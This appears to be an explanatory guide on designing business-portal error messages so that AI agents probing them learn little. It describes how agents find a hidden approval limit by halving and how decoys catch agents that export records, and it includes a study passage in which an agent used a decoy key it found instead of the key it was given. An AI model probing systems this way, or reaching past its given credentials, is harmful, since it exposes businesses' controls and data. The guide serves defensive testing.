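Calder can stop this without keeping the limit secret. It can apply the limit to each supplier's monthly billing total and pay only for goods its warehouse has recorded as delivered. It can also have a manager check a random two percent of smaller invoices. A supplier who read all these rules in Calder's manual still wouldn't know whether a particular false invoice would get through.

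Cryptographers have followed a similar principle since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy has the whole system except the key. A company can replace a leaked key, but it can't easily replace a rule that every clerk knows, former employees remember and suppliers can work out from old invoices. Keeping the rule secret can still delay misuse while Calder builds the better control.

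### Alerts on suspicious patterns

Calder could count how many different order numbers a supplier enters that don't belong to it. This is a better signal than order numbers arriving in sequence, such as 20877, 20878 and 20879, because a sender could avoid a sequence alert by shuffling the numbers. If Calder ignored likely typing errors, it would miss the guesses it most needs to count, such as 20877, which differs from the gasket maker's own order number by a single digit.

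When an agent searches for the limit by halving, each new amount falls between the highest amount the portal has accepted and the lowest it has refused, and that gap keeps shrinking. Once the gap covers a sixteenth of the range, an ordinary invoice would fall in it only about one time in 16 if amounts were evenly spread. Several invoices in a row that fall in the gap are therefore suspicious, unless the supplier is correcting one invoice downwards after a refusal.

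OWASP advises logging and reviewing all failed logins. Calder has to review accepted invoices too. In the example with five attempts, the portal accepted four invoices, so a clerk who reviewed only refusals would have seen what looked like one ordinary mistake. The alert also comes late, because by the time the pattern is clear, the agent has learned most of what it was probing for.

### The case for helpful error messages

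All these defences guard against senders who might be hostile, but most senders aren't. Health insurers have to explain their rejections because honest clinics often get a detail wrong. Vague messages also produce extra traffic when agents keep retrying.

Xu and Wu measured how often agents complete tasks when error messages reveal less. When an agent's login had expired, the five OpenAI models completed 61 percent of tasks after the message "Operation failed." and 82 percent after one that explained the cause. When the agent lacked a permission that logging in again would restore, the models completed no tasks after either message, but 53 percent if the message also named the login tool.

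Any advice in an error message has to be something the agent can do. When the message about the expired login included an instruction to run a terminal command, which agents couldn't do, they completed only 45 percent of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's completion rate fell from 75 percent to 6 percent, usually because it stopped and left the problem to the user. Xu and Wu also examined 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used tool servers. About a third contained a recommended next step, and half of those steps depended on something the server couldn't know about the caller.

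The detail in an error message can matter even in a text adventure. In one example from *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The plain error message listed "Command 1" as not admissible. This meant the second command, because the game's software counts from zero, but a reader could easily think it meant the first. More detailed feedback named the command, "open chest", and included a list of what the model could do instead.

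There is a standard way to give programs such details. Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal (2023), in *Problem Details for HTTP APIs*, define a format for error messages, also known as RFC 9457, because status codes alone often explain too little. Its main parts are:

- "type", a web address that identifies the kind of problem and should lead to an explanation of how to solve it
- "title", a short description that stays the same each time
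- "detail", an explanation of this particular case, which should help the sender correct it
- "instance", an identifier for this occurrence, which support staff can use as a reference number

A program can react to the type without interpreting the wording. The format therefore lets Calder use a precise type for the problems it explains and one broad type for all the others.

In one of the standard's own examples, the reply lists every wrong field at once and gives the permitted colours for one of them. That is harmless for colours, but the same design would make Calder's three codes far easier to find. In another example, an online shop refuses a purchase with "Your current balance is 30, but that costs 50." The account's owner needs that figure, but a thief with a stolen login could also use it to see how much there is to spend. Nottingham and colleagues warn designers to vet the information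 in every kind of error, which the format does not do automatically.

### Which rules to publish

A common solution is to publish the format rules, which reveal nothing about anyone's records, and withhold the details of checks that depend on those records. A patient sender can discover most format rules anyway, so keeping them secret mainly delays honest users.

Publishing works well for dates, file types and permitted order statuses. It also gives agents less reason to probe, because they don't need to guess what is already listed. However, withholding every detail that depends on a record goes too far. Hiding from the gasket maker that its own invoice exceeds the open balance would protect nobody.

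Some format rules are also risky to publish. Calder's approval limit counts as a format rule because it depends only on the amount entered, but publishing it would help people split invoices to stay under it. Calder should publish the limit only after adding controls that still work when everyone knows it.

Fraud scores fit neither category neatly. A score may combine the details of an order with what the company has learned from thousands of past customers, so it depends on their records without revealing any one of them. But it can quickly reveal the rule. Suppose the score adds up points for ten yes-or-no features. If the shop displays the score, a sender can find the points for all ten features in 11 attempts, one to start and one for each feature it changes. If the shop reports only "accepted" or "refused", each attempt gives at most one bit of information. A shop can hide the score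 and still help honest customers by naming something they can fix, such as a billing address that doesn't match the card.

Customers have a good claim to know their own credit limit, but a competitor could use the limits offered to different applicants to work out how the lender judges risk. The lender can tell each verified customer their limit without explaining the formula, and can restrict how often anyone applies. Because the limit is personal, the lender shouldn't give it to someone who has only a card number.

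### When the law requires an explanation, and when it forbids one

In some businesses, the law limits the use of generic error messages. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score.

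The official commentary on Regulation B limits this duty by allowing a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. It also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. Applicants can therefore learn which factors mattered most without learning the threshold.

Money laundering law, by contrast, requires secrecy. When a US bank reports a suspicious transaction to the authorities, the Bank Secrecy Act forbids it to tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report. The rules under the act also prohibit disclosing any information that would reveal that a report exists, so the bank has to consider what customers can infer.

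If a bank explains every delayed payment except those it has reported, its silence reveals the report as clearly as a message would. The bank needs a neutral reply that it also uses for many delayed payments it hasn't reported, just as Calder needs the same reply for missing and hidden orders. If an AI agent answers the bank's customers, it is safest to give the agent no access to the reports, so that it can't disclose them.

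A bank can have both duties at once, for example when it refuses a loan to someone whose transactions it has reported. It must still tell the applicant why it refused. Under the rules, the facts behind a report aren't secret in themselves, so a bank that couldn't verify the applicant's income can give that as the reason, as long as the explanation doesn't reveal the report.

### Defences that researchers have tested on AI agents

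No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much generic messages, equal delays or attempt limits slow an AI agent that is probing a business system. Researchers have mostly tested decoys, which are fake records or passwords that no honest user should touch.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when an owner stops revealing something. A laboratory server held invented records, and a page meant for developers displayed a working access key. A small language model ran 20 sessions against each of three versions of the server.

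| Version of the server | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the server blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Page displays the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page displays a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All the measurable protection for the records came from removing the leak. The decoy added an alarm and a quick way to block the agent. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real key in place and put decoys elsewhere on the server, and a somewhat larger model never interacted with the decoys.

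Ghifiardi told the agent where to look, so the experiment tested whether the agent could exploit a known leak, not whether it could find one. Because there were only 20 sessions, the true success rate after the repair could still be as high as 16 percent, and a stronger model might have found another way to get the information.

Decoys can also catch honest agents. In a separate trial in the study, an agent with a legitimate task had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the developers' page, used the decoy key it found there instead, and was blocked. If Calder planted fake order numbers as an alarm, a supplier's confused agent could set it off too. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, and the server in the experiment blocked agents for only 15 minutes.

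*AgentSnare* (2026) tested 13 fixed decoys and tricks against AI agents that attack websites, and counted how often an agent briefly followed a decoy before returning to its real target. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) lured such agents into an isolated copy of an application. It compared the lure only with having no defence, so it can't show whether the lure works better than an ordinary error message.

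### How to measure leakage

Calder can test its own portal without waiting for better studies. It should first decide what is supposed to be private, as Jahn (2026) advises in *How to prevent account enumeration in login and recovery*. Some companies publish their usernames on purpose, so reporting those as a leak wastes time.

Next, Calder needs a test copy with invented suppliers and orders, cut off from the real portal and the internet. Ghifiardi's laboratory is a reasonable model. It used only made-up records and keys, restricted the agent to one server, capped its requests and running time, and logged every event. Calder should generate random secret values for the copy instead of reusing the real ones.

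ZAP, an open-source security scanner, can do some of the testing without an AI agent. It compares a site's replies to a valid and an invalid username for differences in the text, page title, headers and redirects. Someone still has to interpret the results. In one of its reports, the two replies are "Welcome, admin" and "Invalid username or password", but any working login page would produce that difference when given a correct password.

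Calder should send each request several times, because replies vary for reasons unrelated to the records. Li and colleagues repeated requests in their study of silent failures, and the number of results for one search changed by one between two identical requests. The whole study cost less than eight dollars in data and model fees, so repetition needn't be expensive.

An AI agent can then look for leaks that a fixed comparison would miss, such as a rule that can be inferred only from several messages together. Calder gives the agent written permission and an ordinary supplier's login. Under a US Defense Department requirement, reproduced in Stigaview's *SRG APP 000266 API 000535*, the tester likewise provokes errors from an account without special privileges and reads the responses.

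The agent should finish by stating what it has learned in a form that Calder can check. Calder could give it 100 order numbers, each with an even chance of existing, and ask which exist. An agent that learned nothing would get about 50 right, and would get 60 or more only about once in 35 tests. If the agent gets all 100 right, the portal leaks one bit per order, and if it gets 75, the portal leaks about 0.19 bits per order. For the approval limit, Calder can record how many attempts the agent needs to get within 100 dollars of it.

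A second agent should answer the same questions without access to the portal. If it also guesses that the limit is 5,000 dollars, the first agent may have relied on general knowledge of business rather than on anything the portal revealed. This is another reason to choose the test values at random.

Calder should also measure how much each defence hinders honest suppliers. It can give a third agent 50 invoices with ordinary mistakes, along with the documents needed to correct them, and count how many the portal eventually accepts and how many attempts that takes. If the new message for missing orders cuts the probing agent's score from 100 to about 50 and the third agent still corrects as many invoices as before, the change is worth making. If the third agent gives up on half of them, Calder should try a different wording before changing the real portal.

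A good score doesn't prove that the portal is safe. Several agents in Ghifiardi's trials failed because they kept requesting an address that didn't exist, not because the defences stopped them. Calder therefore has to read the logs to find out why an agent learned little. Delays on a lightly used test copy may also differ from those on a busy portal. Calder should repeat the test whenever it changes the portal or a more capable model comes out.
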